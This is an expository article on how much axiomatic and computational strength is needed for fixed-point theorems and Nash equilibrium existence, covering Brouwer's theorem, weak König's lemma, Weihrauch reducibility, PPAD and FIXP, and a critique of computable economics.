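# How much mathematical strength results about idealized reasoning agents need

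## What it means for a theorem to need an axiom

An idealized reasoning agent is a mathematical model of something that observes, predicts and chooses, usually without limits on memory or running time. Game theorists, decision theorists and logicians study such agents because they can prove, for example, that agents who model one another have strategies that no agent would gain by changing alone, that a program can predict programs of its own kind, or that an agent can rely on its own future reasoning. Many of these results are existence theorems, and many of the proofs use a fixed point, an input that a function maps to itself. Fixed points arise because one agent's prediction depends on a second agent's, which depends on the first. A function can take a pair of predictions and compute what each agent would predict given the other's prediction, and the pair is consistent if the function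 returns it unchanged.

A proof that an idealized reasoning agent exists need not give a programmer a method for building it. Mathematicians call an existence proof constructive if it yields a method for producing the object and avoids the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement either holds or fails. Ordinary mathematics also allows non-constructive proofs. Its standard foundation is ZFC, which consists of the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory (ZF) and the axiom of choice. The axiom of choice lets us pick an element from each set in any family of non-empty sets, even with no rule for picking, and no computation can reproduce a choice that follows no rule.

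A theorem may not need every axiom used in its proof, since another proof may avoid some of them. To show that a theorem needs an axiom, logicians assume the theorem and derive the axiom from it, using a weaker set of assumptions called the base theory. This is called a reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) gives two old examples. The Pythagorean theorem implies Euclid's parallel postulate over the other postulates of geometry, and the claim that any two sets are comparable in size implies the axiom of choice over ZF. Both reversals are informative only because the base theory does not already prove the axiom.

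Four questions apply to every theorem of this kind. Which axioms prove it? How uncomputable is the object it guarantees? Can one procedure select such an object uniformly, that is, from the data of any instance of the problem? How many steps does it take to compute the object or something near it? The same theorem can have a reassuring answer to one question and a discouraging answer to another. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have equilibria, is simple enough to illustrate all four.

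### A ladder of theories

A set of natural numbers is computable if some program decides, for every number, whether it belongs to the set. The halting set, which contains the numbers assigned to programs that eventually stop, is the standard example of an uncomputable set. A set is limit computable if some program can approximate it by giving an answer for each number and changing that answer only finitely often. The program need not indicate when an answer is final. The halting set is limit computable because a program can run any given program, answer "never stops" at first, and switch its answer if the given program stops. An oracle is an imaginary black box that answers membership questions about one fixed set, computable or not, and that a program may consult while it runs. The limit computable sets are exactly those that a program can compute with an oracle for the halting set.

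Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s, studies which axioms are needed to prove theorems about objects that sets of natural numbers can encode. These objects include continuous functions and real numbers. A real number can be encoded as a sequence of fractions in which the nth is within 2⁻ⁿ of all later ones. The usual base theory is RCA₀, which, roughly, guarantees only that computable sets exist. Its axioms remain true if "set" means "computable set", so RCA₀ cannot prove a theorem that is false under that reading.

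The next theory up, WKL₀, adds weak König's lemma (WKL), which says that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. A binary tree here is a collection of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every initial segment of its members. The lemma fails when only computable sets are allowed, because Stephen Kleene found an infinite computable tree with no computable path. One such tree comes from numbering all programs and keeping a string of length k if no program n below k, run on input n for k steps, outputs the string's bit in position n. The tree contains strings of every length, since each bit can be chosen to differ from the corresponding program's output. But if some program e computed an infinite path, its output on input e would be the path's bit in position e, which the construction rules out.

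ZF proves weak König's lemma without the axiom of choice, because the rule "take the leftmost infinite path" picks out a path in every infinite binary tree. A program cannot follow this rule, since no finite inspection of a tree shows that a branch goes on forever.

ACA₀ is stronger than WKL₀ and guarantees the existence of every set that a formula of arithmetic can define, including the halting set. It is equivalent over RCA₀ to the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. ATR₀ is stronger still and allows such definitions to be repeated along any countable well-ordering, including past every finite stage.

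RCA₀ and ACA₀ supply sets by definition, since for any formula of the permitted kind they prove that the set of numbers satisfying it exists. WKL₀ differs because weak König's lemma guarantees a path without specifying which one. *Set existence principles and closure conditions* (Eastaugh 2018) reports a result of Walter Dean and Sean Walsh that no collection of arithmetical axioms of the definitional form is equivalent to the lemma. Adding the lemma to RCA₀ does not increase its consistency strength, and the later discussion of axioms and running programs covers the consequences for programs.

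### Fixed points on a line

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function f from the cube [0,1]ⁿ to itself has a fixed point. In one dimension, this is a form of the intermediate value theorem: the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it meets the diagonal. Shioji and Tanaka (1988), in *Fixed Point Theory in Weak Second-Order Arithmetic*, prove this case in RCA₀ by bisection. If f(q) = q for some rational q, then q is a fixed point. Otherwise f moves the midpoint of the interval left or right, and we can tell which by computing f there to enough digits. We then keep the half whose endpoints f moves towards each other, and repeat. The intervals shrink to a fixed point, so every computable function from [0,1] to itself has a computable fixed point.

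This proof is not constructive, for all that. It begins with "either some fraction is fixed or none is" and offers no means of telling which. A small family of functions shows that the gap is real. For a number c close to zero, let

f_c(x) = c + min(max(x, 1/3), 2/3).

If c is positive, the only fixed point is 2/3 + c. If c is negative, it is 1/3 + c. If c is zero, every point of the middle third is fixed. Suppose a single program could read any c digit by digit and return a fixed point x. If x is above 0.4, c cannot be negative, and if x is below 0.6, c cannot be positive. A rough value of x is enough to confirm at least one of these bounds, so the program would establish, for every real number c, either c ≤ 0 or c ≥ 0. Logicians call this principle LLPO, the lesser limited principle of omniscience. It cannot be proved constructively because no finite approximation of c is guaranteed to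 be enough. Even after a million zeros, the next digit could make c positive or negative.

Each f_c has a fixed point that some program computes, then, and no program finds one for all of them.

### Near misses and exact hits

In two dimensions a point can move in any direction, not just left or right, so bisection no longer works. Sperner's lemma, a fact about coloured triangulations, replaces it. Kawai (2026), in *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma*, uses the lemma to prove constructively that for every ε > 0 a uniformly continuous map moves some point by less than ε. Working on a triangle is convenient, and a triangle can be continuously deformed into a square.

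Every point of the triangle has three non-negative weights that add up to 1 and measure how close the point lies to each corner. The procedure cuts the triangle into a fine mesh of small triangles and examines the mesh points in turn. It cannot compare real numbers exactly, as LLPO shows, so it uses two overlapping tests. The first confirms that f moves the point by less than ε, and the second confirms that f moves it by more than ε/2. At least one test always succeeds. If any point passes the first test, the search ends.

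Suppose the search fails. Then at each mesh point some weight falls by a definite amount, since the weights sum to 1 both before and after the move and cannot all rise. Label each point with one such weight. A weight that is zero along a side of the triangle cannot fall there, so its label never appears on that side. Sperner's lemma therefore applies, and the number of small triangles with all three labels is odd, so there is at least one. At its corner labelled 1 the first weight falls, so another weight rises, say the second. At its corner labelled 2 the second weight falls by a definite amount. If the mesh is fine enough, this contradicts the uniform continuity of f, because the two corners are so close that their weights must change by nearly the same amounts. The search must therefore succeed.

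All of this is finite combinatorics. But a point that a function barely moves may be far from any fixed point. For example, when c is one billionth, f_c moves the point 1/3 by one billionth, but its only fixed point is just past 2/3.

Compactness, which means that any covering of the cube by open regions contains a finite covering, closes the gap. It makes every continuous function on the cube uniformly continuous, so the mesh argument applies, and it ensures that the distance from x to f(x) attains a minimum. Since that distance gets below every ε, the minimum is zero, and any point where it is attained is fixed. Minagawa (2025), in *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Sperner's lemma*, isolates what Sperner's lemma leaves out by moving to the rational numbers, where the lemma still holds. A function on the rationals between 1 and 2 can send everything below √2 to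 2 and everything above √2 to 1. This function is continuous, since it could only jump at √2, which is not rational. It has no fixed point, or even an approximate one, because it moves every number by more than 0.4.

Textbook proofs often finish by taking a sequence of ever better approximate fixed points and extracting a convergent subsequence with the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which requires ACA₀. The argument that uses the minimum needs only WKL₀, so judging the strength of Brouwer's theorem by the textbook proof would place it one level too high.

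### Orevkov's map

In 1963 V. P. Orevkov showed that some step beyond computable mathematics is unavoidable by constructing a map of the square that moves every computable point. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter 2008) sketches the construction, starting from Kleene's tree. Each dead end of the tree is a binary string, and it corresponds to the interval of real numbers whose binary digits begin with that string. No infinite path through the tree is computable, so the digits of a computable number eventually reach a dead end. After some trimming, this gives a computable list of intervals that cover every computable number between 0 and 1, but not every real number, and that overlap at most at their endpoints. The products of pairs of these intervals are rectangles that together cover every computable point of the square.

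Orevkov builds the map one rectangle at a time, sending every computable point to the edge of the square and leaving points on the edge where they are. When he adds a rectangle, the map is not yet defined on part of its boundary, so he can squash the rectangle onto the sides where the map is defined and reuse those values. He then rotates the square by a quarter-turn. Interior computable points end up on the edge and edge points move round it, so the finished map leaves no computable point where it was.

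The map is defined only at computable points and has no continuous extension to the whole square, which weakens it as a counterexample to a theorem about continuous functions. In 1985 Günter Baigger constructed a map that is computable and continuous on the entire square. At each stage, the map pushes points towards a target on the diagonal, and the successive targets converge to a point with uncomputable coordinates. The map has fixed points by Brouwer's theorem, but all of them are uncomputable. The direction of the push has to turn gradually from one target to the next, which requires a second dimension because a push along a line can't change from left to right without stopping.

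Shioji and Tanaka use Orevkov's idea to prove a reversal. Suppose, in RCA₀, that weak König's lemma fails. Then the interval [0,1] is not compact, so some sequence of rational intervals covers it but no finite number of them do. Orevkov's construction uses these intervals to produce a continuous map from the square to itself with no fixed point. So Brouwer's theorem for the square implies weak König's lemma, and since WKL₀ proves Brouwer's theorem in every finite dimension, the two are equivalent over RCA₀.

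That argument is a proof by contradiction in classical logic, and a constructivist could ask whether the equivalence survives without excluded middle. Errett Bishop's school of constructive mathematics, the best known, can't separate the principles involved, because it assumes a countable form of the axiom of choice, which makes Brouwer's theorem, weak König's lemma, LLPO and even the intermediate value theorem all equivalent. In 2026 Kawai addressed the question in a weaker system, EL₀, which becomes RCA₀ when excluded middle is added. In EL₀, LLPO alone does not prove Brouwer's theorem. If it did, RCA₀ would also prove the theorem, since excluded middle implies LLPO, and RCA₀ would then prove weak König's lemma, which it does not.

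Kawai wants a map whose fixed points encode paths, rather than a contradiction. Given any infinite binary tree, the map should move every point whose coordinates both lie in dead-end intervals. A fixed point (x, y) then has at least one coordinate whose binary digits never leave the tree, and LLPO, which Brouwer's theorem implies, identifies such a coordinate. One step needs repair. Kawai defines the map as a limit of averages and assumes that it is continuous and that it sends every point with two dead-end coordinates to the edge of the square before applying a quarter-turn. For a tree like Kleene's, such points come arbitrarily close to every point of the square. If the map were continuous, it would therefore send the whole square to its edge, keeping the edge fixed until the quarter-turn, which Brouwer's theorem rules out. The equivalence still seems safe, because Baigger's map is continuous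 everywhere and has the property the argument uses.

### How much oracle power a fixed point takes

Uncomputable problems vary enormously in difficulty, and finding a fixed point of a computable map is among the easier ones. Potgieter describes how to translate this problem into finding a path through a tree. For a computable map f from a square to itself, the procedure repeatedly divides the square into quarters and discards a small square once a computation shows that f moves every point in it. The remaining squares form a computable tree, and any infinite path through it is a nested sequence of squares that shrinks to a fixed point. Anything that finds infinite paths through computable trees can therefore find fixed points of computable maps.

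An oracle has PA degree if it can compute a path through every infinite computable binary tree. The name comes from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, because an oracle that consistently decides every sentence of arithmetic in line with those axioms has exactly this power. Every path through a tree of the self-avoiding kind described above has PA degree, so finding a path through such a tree is as hard as for any infinite computable binary tree. Applying Baigger's construction to such a tree gives a map whose fixed points all have PA degree.

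An oracle for the halting set is enough to find an infinite path through an infinite computable binary tree. At each fork, a program can use the oracle to check whether the tree above the left branch is infinite, then go left if it is and right if not. But the halting set is more than the task requires. *Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination* (Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare, 2010) surveys what one can do with less. The central result is the low basis theorem, proved by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare in 1972, which states that every such tree has a path that is low. A path is low if the halting problem for programs with that path as an oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. A low path cannot compute the halting set, since the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle is strictly harder than the original.

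*A Proof of the Low Basis Theorem* (Maia, 2023) presents the argument almost as an algorithm. It goes through all oracle programs one at a time. For each program, it considers the strings in the current tree on which the program has not stopped when it uses the string as its oracle. If there are infinitely many, they become the new tree, and the program runs forever on every remaining path. If there are finitely many, the tree stays the same, and the program stops on every path. An ordinary halting oracle is enough to tell which case holds, and therefore to compute both the path that the shrinking trees determine and whether each program stops when it uses that path as its oracle.

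Two refinements of the low basis theorem matter for agents. Jockusch and Soare also proved that a single low set can compute a path through every infinite computable binary tree, so low sets of PA degree exist. And in a limit-computable version of the proof, which Diamondstone and colleagues date to about 1969, the guess about whether program number e stops changes at most 2ᵉ⁺¹ times. A computer can therefore approximate such a path by guessing and revising, though it can never confirm that the part written so far is final. The low basis theorem also separates WKL₀ from ACA₀, since it yields a model of WKL₀ that does not contain the halting set and in which ACA₀ therefore fails.

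### Selection and cost

Each map has a low fixed point, but this does not give a method for finding a fixed point from the map. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) studies that task. One problem is reducible to another there if a program can solve the first with a single call to a solver for the second. In two or more dimensions, finding a fixed point of a given map is equivalent in this sense to finding a path through a given tree. In one dimension, it is equivalent to finding a point that the intermediate value theorem guarantees. This is strictly easier than the task in higher dimensions, but the functions f_c show that no program can do it.

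The equivalence does not carry over directly from reverse mathematics. A fixed point of a Baigger-style map is a pair of numbers, at least one of which encodes a path, and no program can reliably tell which. That is enough to prove that a path exists, but a procedure must produce one, so Brattka and colleagues needed different constructions. They used a fairly simple geometric construction in three or more dimensions and a much more involved one for the square. They also describe the task corresponding to weak König's lemma as infinitely many LLPO decisions made in parallel.

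Brattka and colleagues prove that limiting how much a map stretches distances does not make a fixed point easier to find if the limit allows any stretching at all. Even when a map never stretches distances, a program can fail to find a fixed point, as with f_c. The difficulty disappears if the map shrinks all distances by a fixed factor, because the fixed point is then unique and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to it.

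The difference also affects running time. If a map halves all distances, applying it ten times reduces the distance to its fixed point by a factor of about a thousand in any dimension. An exhaustive search in the style of Sperner's lemma that divides each side of a ten-dimensional cube into a thousand parts must check 10³⁰ small cubes. The point it finds barely moves under the map, but may be far from any fixed point.

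## Nash equilibria in finite and continuous games

A finite game has finitely many players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a table that gives every player's payoff for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser would rather have chosen the other side. But if both players toss their coins, neither can do better on average by changing strategy alone. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has one.

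The theorem follows from Brouwer's by way of a single formula, which Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, sets out. Let x_ij be the probability that player i chooses action j. Let g_ij be the gain that player i would make by switching entirely to action j while everyone else carries on as before. Nash's function replaces each x_ij with

(x_ij + max(0, g_ij)) / (1 + Σ_k max(0, g_ik)).

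This raises the probability of actions that would do better than the current strategy, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The function is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, which is a set of strategies that it leaves unchanged. At the fixed point, player i's gains average to zero when weighted by the probabilities x_ij, because the payoff of a mixed strategy is the weighted average of the payoffs of its actions. Some action that the player plays with positive probability therefore has a gain of zero or less. For that action the numerator is just x_ij, so the formula can return x_ij only if the denominator is 1, which means that player i has no action with a positive gain. The same holds for every player, so the fixed point is an equilibrium.

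WKL₀ proves Brouwer's theorem in every finite dimension, so it also proves Nash's theorem. But this gives only an upper bound on the strength Nash's theorem needs. Nash's function is built from the payoffs with arithmetic and max, and is much simpler than the maps of Orevkov and Baigger.

### Guessing which actions to use

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it plays with positive probability. In an equilibrium, all the actions in a player's support must give that player the same expected payoff, and no other action may give a higher one. If there are two players and we guess both supports, these conditions become linear equations and inequalities in the unknown probabilities. There are finitely many guesses, and by Nash's theorem at least one has a solution. When the payoffs are rational numbers, a program can try every guess and solve for the probabilities exactly.

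With three players the equations are no longer linear, because a payoff depends on the product of two opponents' probabilities. The solutions can be irrational even if the payoffs are whole numbers. V. Bubelis showed in 1979 that for every algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients) between 0 and 1, there is a three-player game in which one player takes a certain action with exactly that probability in every equilibrium. A program can still compute such solutions to any number of digits.

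Payoffs that are arbitrary real numbers are harder to handle, because a program can only read approximations to them. It can detect that a guess about the supports has no solution, but it can't always confirm that a guess has one. Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, prove that a program can still find an equilibrium if it may erase its output and start again a limited number of times, where the limit depends on the size of the game. For any single game with computable payoffs, a second program can begin from the last restart with the necessary information built in. This second program never erases anything, so it computes an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. Every finite game with computable payoffs therefore has a computable equilibrium, whereas Baigger's map has no computable fixed point.

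No ordinary program can do this for all games, even those with one player and two actions. Let the actions be worth 0 and x, and let p be the probability of choosing the second. In equilibrium, p must be 1 if x is positive and 0 if x is negative, but it can take any value if x is zero. Suppose a program could read x and return a suitable p. If p is above 1/3, then x ≥ 0, and if p is below 2/3, then x ≤ 0. As with the fixed points of f_c, the program would establish either x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 0 for every x, which is LLPO.

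Crook and Pauly think this result undermines a common justification of Nash equilibrium, that rational players would arrive at it. If each player can work out their own part of an equilibrium, then together they have computed the whole. The difficulty arises only when a game has several equilibria. Crook and Pauly show that a program can compute the equilibrium of any game that has exactly one. It can also compute a player's equilibrium payoff whenever all the equilibria give that player the same payoff, even if it cannot find any of them. This condition always holds in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so a program can always compute the value of such a game.

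### Dividing by a number that may be zero

A single player with several actions only has to compare payoffs, but two players may have to divide to find an equilibrium. In *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?*, Pauly (2009) measures exactly how hard the selection problem is, using robust division as the unit of difficulty. Given real numbers with 0 ≤ a ≤ b, robust division returns a/b if b is positive and any number if b is zero. This is difficult because no program can always tell whether b is zero.

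A variant of matching pennies computes such a division. The first player wins a if both choose heads, b − a if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise, and the second player loses whatever the first wins. If b is positive, the second player must choose tails with probability a/b in equilibrium. If the probability were lower, the first player would do better to choose heads, and if it were higher, tails. In either case, the second player would then want to change strategy. If b is zero, all payoffs are zero and every strategy is part of an equilibrium.

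Robust division can be used to solve LLPO. Dividing max(x, 0) by |x| gives 1 if x is positive and 0 if x is negative, so a rough value of the quotient rules out one sign. But LLPO cannot be used to carry out robust division, however many comparisons we allow. Suppose the comparisons had n possible combinations of answers. For each combination, the rest would be an ordinary computation, so its output would vary continuously with a and b. Let a and b shrink to zero while a/b stays fixed at one of the n + 1 values 1, 1/2, ..., 1/(n + 1). Two of these ratios must lead to the same combination infinitely often. The output for that combination would then have to approach two different values as a and b reach zero, which is impossible for a continuous function.

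Pauly's main result is that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is equivalent to carrying out finitely many robust divisions in parallel. One direction is simple because two players can play several games at once and add up the payoffs. One large game can therefore contain any number of divisions, and an equilibrium of the large game yields an equilibrium of each part. For the other direction, Pauly guesses the supports and solves the resulting inequalities by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. This involves dividing by coefficients that may be zero, but an inequality with a zero coefficient doesn't restrict the unknown, and Pauly orders the steps so that a meaningless quotient never overrides a meaningful one.

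The same classification holds for zero-sum games and for correlated equilibria, in which players can act on a shared random signal. When payoffs are fractions, several questions about correlated equilibria have fast algorithms, while the same questions about Nash equilibria are NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. So two problems can be equally hard for a program that reads real numbers but differ greatly in running time when the payoffs are fractions.

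Pauly wrote that his argument extends directly to more than two players, but Crook and Pauly later treated that case as unsolved. They show that two rounds of robust divisions are enough, where the second round may use the answers from the first. They think one round is probably enough but could not prove it.

Selecting an equilibrium of a finite game is strictly easier than finding an infinite path through a binary tree. If finitely many restarts were enough to find paths, the argument that gave each finite game a computable equilibrium would also give Kleene's tree a computable path, but it has none. Brattka and colleagues proved that finding a Brouwer fixed point in two or more dimensions is as hard as finding a path, so deriving Nash's theorem from Brouwer's makes selecting an equilibrium look harder than it is.

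Randomness gives only limited help. Crook and Pauly describe a program that guesses by tossing coins and reports a failure if a guess proves wrong. It has a positive chance of success on every game, but no program can compute from the game how small that chance might be. Another program's chance of success has a known lower limit that depends on the size of the game, but when it fails, it may stop producing digits without any sign that no more will come.

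### Games with infinitely many actions

In a continuous game, each player chooses a point from a compact space, such as the interval [0,1], and the payoffs vary continuously with the choices. A mixed strategy is a probability measure on that space. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that every continuous game with finitely many players has a mixed equilibrium.

A natural proof that continuous games have mixed Nash equilibria replaces the space of actions with finer and finer grids, finds an equilibrium of each finite game, and extracts a convergent subsequence. NingNing Peng, Weiguang Peng and Takeshi Yamazaki gave this proof in ACA₀ in 2023. They also showed that the principle used in the last step, which supplies convergent subsequences of probability measures, is equivalent to ACA₀, and they asked whether the existence of equilibria implies ACA₀ too. Peng and Peng (2026) show in *The Reverse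 Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* that it does not, because the existence of equilibria is equivalent over RCA₀ to WKL₀, which is weaker than ACA₀.

Their proof in WKL₀ does not use the subsequence. They describe a mixed strategy by the average value it gives to each function in a countable list, and they express the equilibrium condition as infinitely many inequalities between these averages, each with a small margin of error. Any finite set of these inequalities involves only finitely many alternative actions. If we restrict the players to those actions, Nash's theorem for finite games gives strategies that satisfy the set. Compactness then gives strategies that satisfy all the inequalities at once, and since the margins shrink to zero, these strategies form an exact equilibrium.

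The equivalence assumes that the data showing each player's action space to be compact are given together as a single object. If we know only that such data exist for each player separately, collecting them can require an axiom that WKL₀ does not prove, and the exact strength of the theorem is then unknown. The answer to the 2023 question is the same in both cases, because the model that separates WKL₀ from ACA₀ has the ordinary natural numbers. Every game in that model therefore has finitely many players in the ordinary sense, so their data can be combined and an equilibrium exists.

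Peng and Peng use a one-player game for the reversal. Given an infinite binary tree T, the player chooses an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. For every m ≥ 1, the player incurs a penalty of 2⁻ᵐ if the first m bits of the sequence are not in T, and the payoff is minus the total penalty. If two sequences agree on their first k bits, their payoffs differ by at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the payoff is continuous.

Since T is infinite, it contains strings of every length. A player who follows a string of length N in T and then adds zeros incurs a penalty of at most 2⁻ᴺ. An equilibrium strategy must do at least as well for every N, so its expected penalty is zero, and it leaves the tree with probability zero. We can use this strategy to find a path through T. The root has probability one, and each node's probability is divided between its two branches. Starting at the root, we estimate the probabilities of both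 branches closely enough to be certain that one is positive, follow that branch, and repeat. The path never leaves T, because strings outside T have probability zero.

If T is Kleene's tree, the payoffs are computable but no equilibrium is. This game has only one player, so strategic interaction is not the cause. The best possible payoff is zero, but no program can produce a strategy that achieves it. But the equilibria need not be very uncomputable. A computable tree can represent all the inequalities for a game with computable data, so some equilibrium is low by the low basis theorem.

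The example with actions worth 0 and x becomes just as hard when infinitely many players face it at once. Peng and Peng consider games in which player i chooses a number x_i between 0 and 1 and receives r_i x_i. In a special case of their argument, r_i is 2⁻ᵗ if program i, run on input i, stops after t steps with output 0, −2⁻ᵗ if it stops after t steps with output 1, and 0 otherwise. We can compute r_i to within 2⁻ᵗ by running program i for t steps. In equilibrium, player i's average choice is 1 if the output is 0, and 0 if the output is 1. Rounding all the averages to 0 or 1 gives a sequence that no program computes, because program i would be wrong in position i. Each player makes one of the infinitely many LLPO decisions that together amount to weak König's lemma.

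Smoother payoffs do not make equilibria easier to find in symmetric zero-sum games on the unit interval, where the first player's payoff A(x, y) equals −A(y, x). Peng and Peng allow only payoffs that are entire functions, meaning power series that converge everywhere, with fractions as coefficients and with fixed bounds on their size. They show that the existence of equilibria in these games is still equivalent to WKL₀.

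The tree now enters through a payoff of the form

A(x, y) = Σ_j w_j (f_j(x) O_j(y) − O_j(x) f_j(y)),

where the w_j are positive weights and the f_j and O_j are polynomials. Each O_j is orthogonal to the other O's and to all the f's, which means that the integral of their product is zero. Peng and Peng show that against an equilibrium strategy every reply has an expected payoff of exactly zero, and orthogonality then forces the average of every f_j under that strategy to be zero as well. They choose the f_j so that these equations describe a flow through the tree. One unit enters at the root, the amount at each node is the sum of the amounts at its two branches, and nothing reaches a string outside the tree. Following a branch with a nonzero amount at every step gives an infinite path. The amounts may be negative, but the argument only needs them not to be zero. Symmetry guarantees that such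 a game is worth zero to both players, so here too they can know what the game is worth and have no program for playing it perfectly.

Solving a game can be harder without compactness. In 1957 Michael Rabin described a game with three moves, each a natural number, in which a program can determine who has won any finished play. The second player has a winning strategy but no computable one. Crook and Pauly note that finding a winning strategy for games of this kind is strictly harder than finding a path through a binary tree.

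### Almost in equilibrium and near an equilibrium

A set of strategies, one for each player, is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. If the payoffs are rational, a program can find an ε-equilibrium by listing all sets of strategies with rational probabilities and checking each one. Nash's theorem, which WKL₀ proves, guarantees that the search ends. RCA₀ can prove this too, because the claim that some set of rational probabilities gives an ε-equilibrium is a statement of arithmetic, and by a theorem of Leo Harrington, RCA₀ proves every statement of arithmetic that WKL₀ proves.

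Peng and Peng extend this to continuous games. They choose a grid of actions fine enough that moving to the nearest grid point hardly affects the payoffs, round the payoffs to fractions, and search the resulting finite game. So RCA₀ proves that for every ε > 0, a continuous game with finitely many players has an ε-equilibrium that uses finitely many actions with rational probabilities. The result also covers infinitely many players if a single bound controls how quickly all their payoffs can change, because all but finitely many players can then be left at a default action. Without such a bound, leaving players at a default action may fail. For example, if every player receives 0 for choosing 0 and 1 for choosing 1, any player left at 0 could gain 1 by switching.

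In the tree game, an ε-equilibrium may be far from every exact equilibrium. To get within a thousandth of the best payoff, the player can take any string of length 10 in the tree and continue it with zeros, since the penalty is at most 1/1024. But the string may lead to a dead end, and every infinite path may begin with the opposite bit. Searching deeper helps in principle, because for every k there is a depth N such that the first k bits of any string of length N in the tree begin an infinite path. But no program can compute N from k for Kleene's tree, because it could then be used to compute an infinite path, and Kleene's tree has no computable one.

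In finite games whose payoffs are fractions, a program can always get near an exact equilibrium, and the question is how long this takes. Suppose one player chooses between actions worth 0 and one billionth. Always choosing the first is an ε-equilibrium for ε equal to one billionth, but the only exact equilibrium is always choosing the second. A smaller ε rules out this mistake, and writing it takes hardly more digits than writing the payoff. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, prove that for any two-player game and any desired distance, there is a similar ε such that every ε-equilibrium lies within that distance of an exact one. The length of this ε is polynomial in the lengths of the game and the distance, all written in binary.

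This fails for three players. Etessami and Yannakakis construct games with a single equilibrium in which an action's probability is close to 0 in the exact equilibrium but close to 1 in some ε-equilibrium, or the reverse. This can happen even when ε is so small that writing it out takes exponentially many digits. The reason is that three-player games can encode the multiplication of probabilities. Squaring 1/2 forty times gives a number with about a trillion binary zeros after the point, and a small game can encode those forty steps and have an equilibrium that depends on the result.

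Computer scientists therefore measure the difficulty of the two tasks separately. For ε-equilibria the relevant class of problems is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced. In its defining problem, we have a directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a fast program that finds the neighbours of any node. We are given a node where a path begins and must find another node where a path begins or ends. One must exist, because the path from the given node can't return to itself or go on forever. But the graph may have exponentially many nodes, so following the path may take exponentially long.

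The Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games has this form. It moves from one pair of candidate supports to the next until it reaches an equilibrium, which proves Nash's theorem for two players without any fixed-point theorem. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, and so is finding an ε-equilibrium with any number of players. A fast algorithm for either problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) observes that any proof that the ε-equilibrium problem belongs to PPAD must contain a proof that ε-equilibria exist.

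Accepting lower accuracy makes the problem somewhat easier. *Computing Nash Equilibria* gives evidence that no algorithm runs in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. For a fixed ε, however, Yannakakis reports an algorithm that takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. None of these problems is likely to be NP-hard, although finding the equilibrium with the highest payoff is, even for two players.

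Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players belongs to a different class, FIXP, which Etessami and Yannakakis defined to classify such problems. FIXP consists of the problems of finding a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, max and min. Finding a three-player equilibrium is complete for this class, which helps explain why proofs of Nash's theorem for three or more players rely on Brouwer's theorem or a related theorem. If the functions may multiply only by constants, the class shrinks to PPAD.

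Etessami and Yannakakis also show that getting near an exact three-player equilibrium, even with an error of almost 1/2 in a single probability, is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. This comparison can be difficult because the two sides may agree to many digits. When they wrote, the problem had been open since the 1970s, and nobody had even found a general way to check a proposed answer quickly.

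### Velupillai's criticism of economics

The usual proof that market equilibria exist is much like the proof of Nash's theorem. Prices are in equilibrium if demand does not exceed supply for any good, and equals supply for every good with a positive price. The proof applies Brouwer's theorem to a function that raises the prices of goods in short supply. Hirofumi Uzawa showed that, conversely, the existence of equilibrium prices implies Brouwer's theorem.

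The economist K. Vela Velupillai has long argued that this makes the core of economic theory non-constructive and uncomputable. In *Uncomputability and undecidability in economic theory* (2009), he blames the subject's reliance on real analysis. He claims that no procedure can decide what a maximizing agent should choose, and that "computable general equilibrium" modelling, an applied field that calculates equilibrium prices for whole economies, is neither computable nor constructive.

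On choice he has a point. An agent with actions worth 0 and x cannot pick the better one by any general procedure if x is an arbitrary real number. Douglas Bridges showed in 2004 that the minimax theorem for zero-sum games also implies LLPO, so it has no constructive proof. There are even computable markets without computable equilibrium prices, as Uzawa's construction shows. Let f be a continuous function from price lists to price lists, where the prices in each list add up to 1, and define the demand in excess of supply at prices p as

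f(p) − [(p·f(p)) / (p·p)] p,

where p·q stands for the sum of the products p_i q_i. In equilibrium, f(p) must be a multiple of p, and since both add up to 1, they are equal. Equilibrium prices are therefore fixed points of f. With three goods, f can be a version of Baigger's map on a triangle, and then no equilibrium is computable.

A program that can compute f can also compute the market's excess demand, because the formula uses only sums, products and a division by p·p, which is at least 1/n when there are n goods. The uncomputability arises only when we look for the equilibrium. Velupillai claims that even the step from f to the market is beyond any algorithm, because f may not be computable at every p, but this is an objection to f rather than to the construction.

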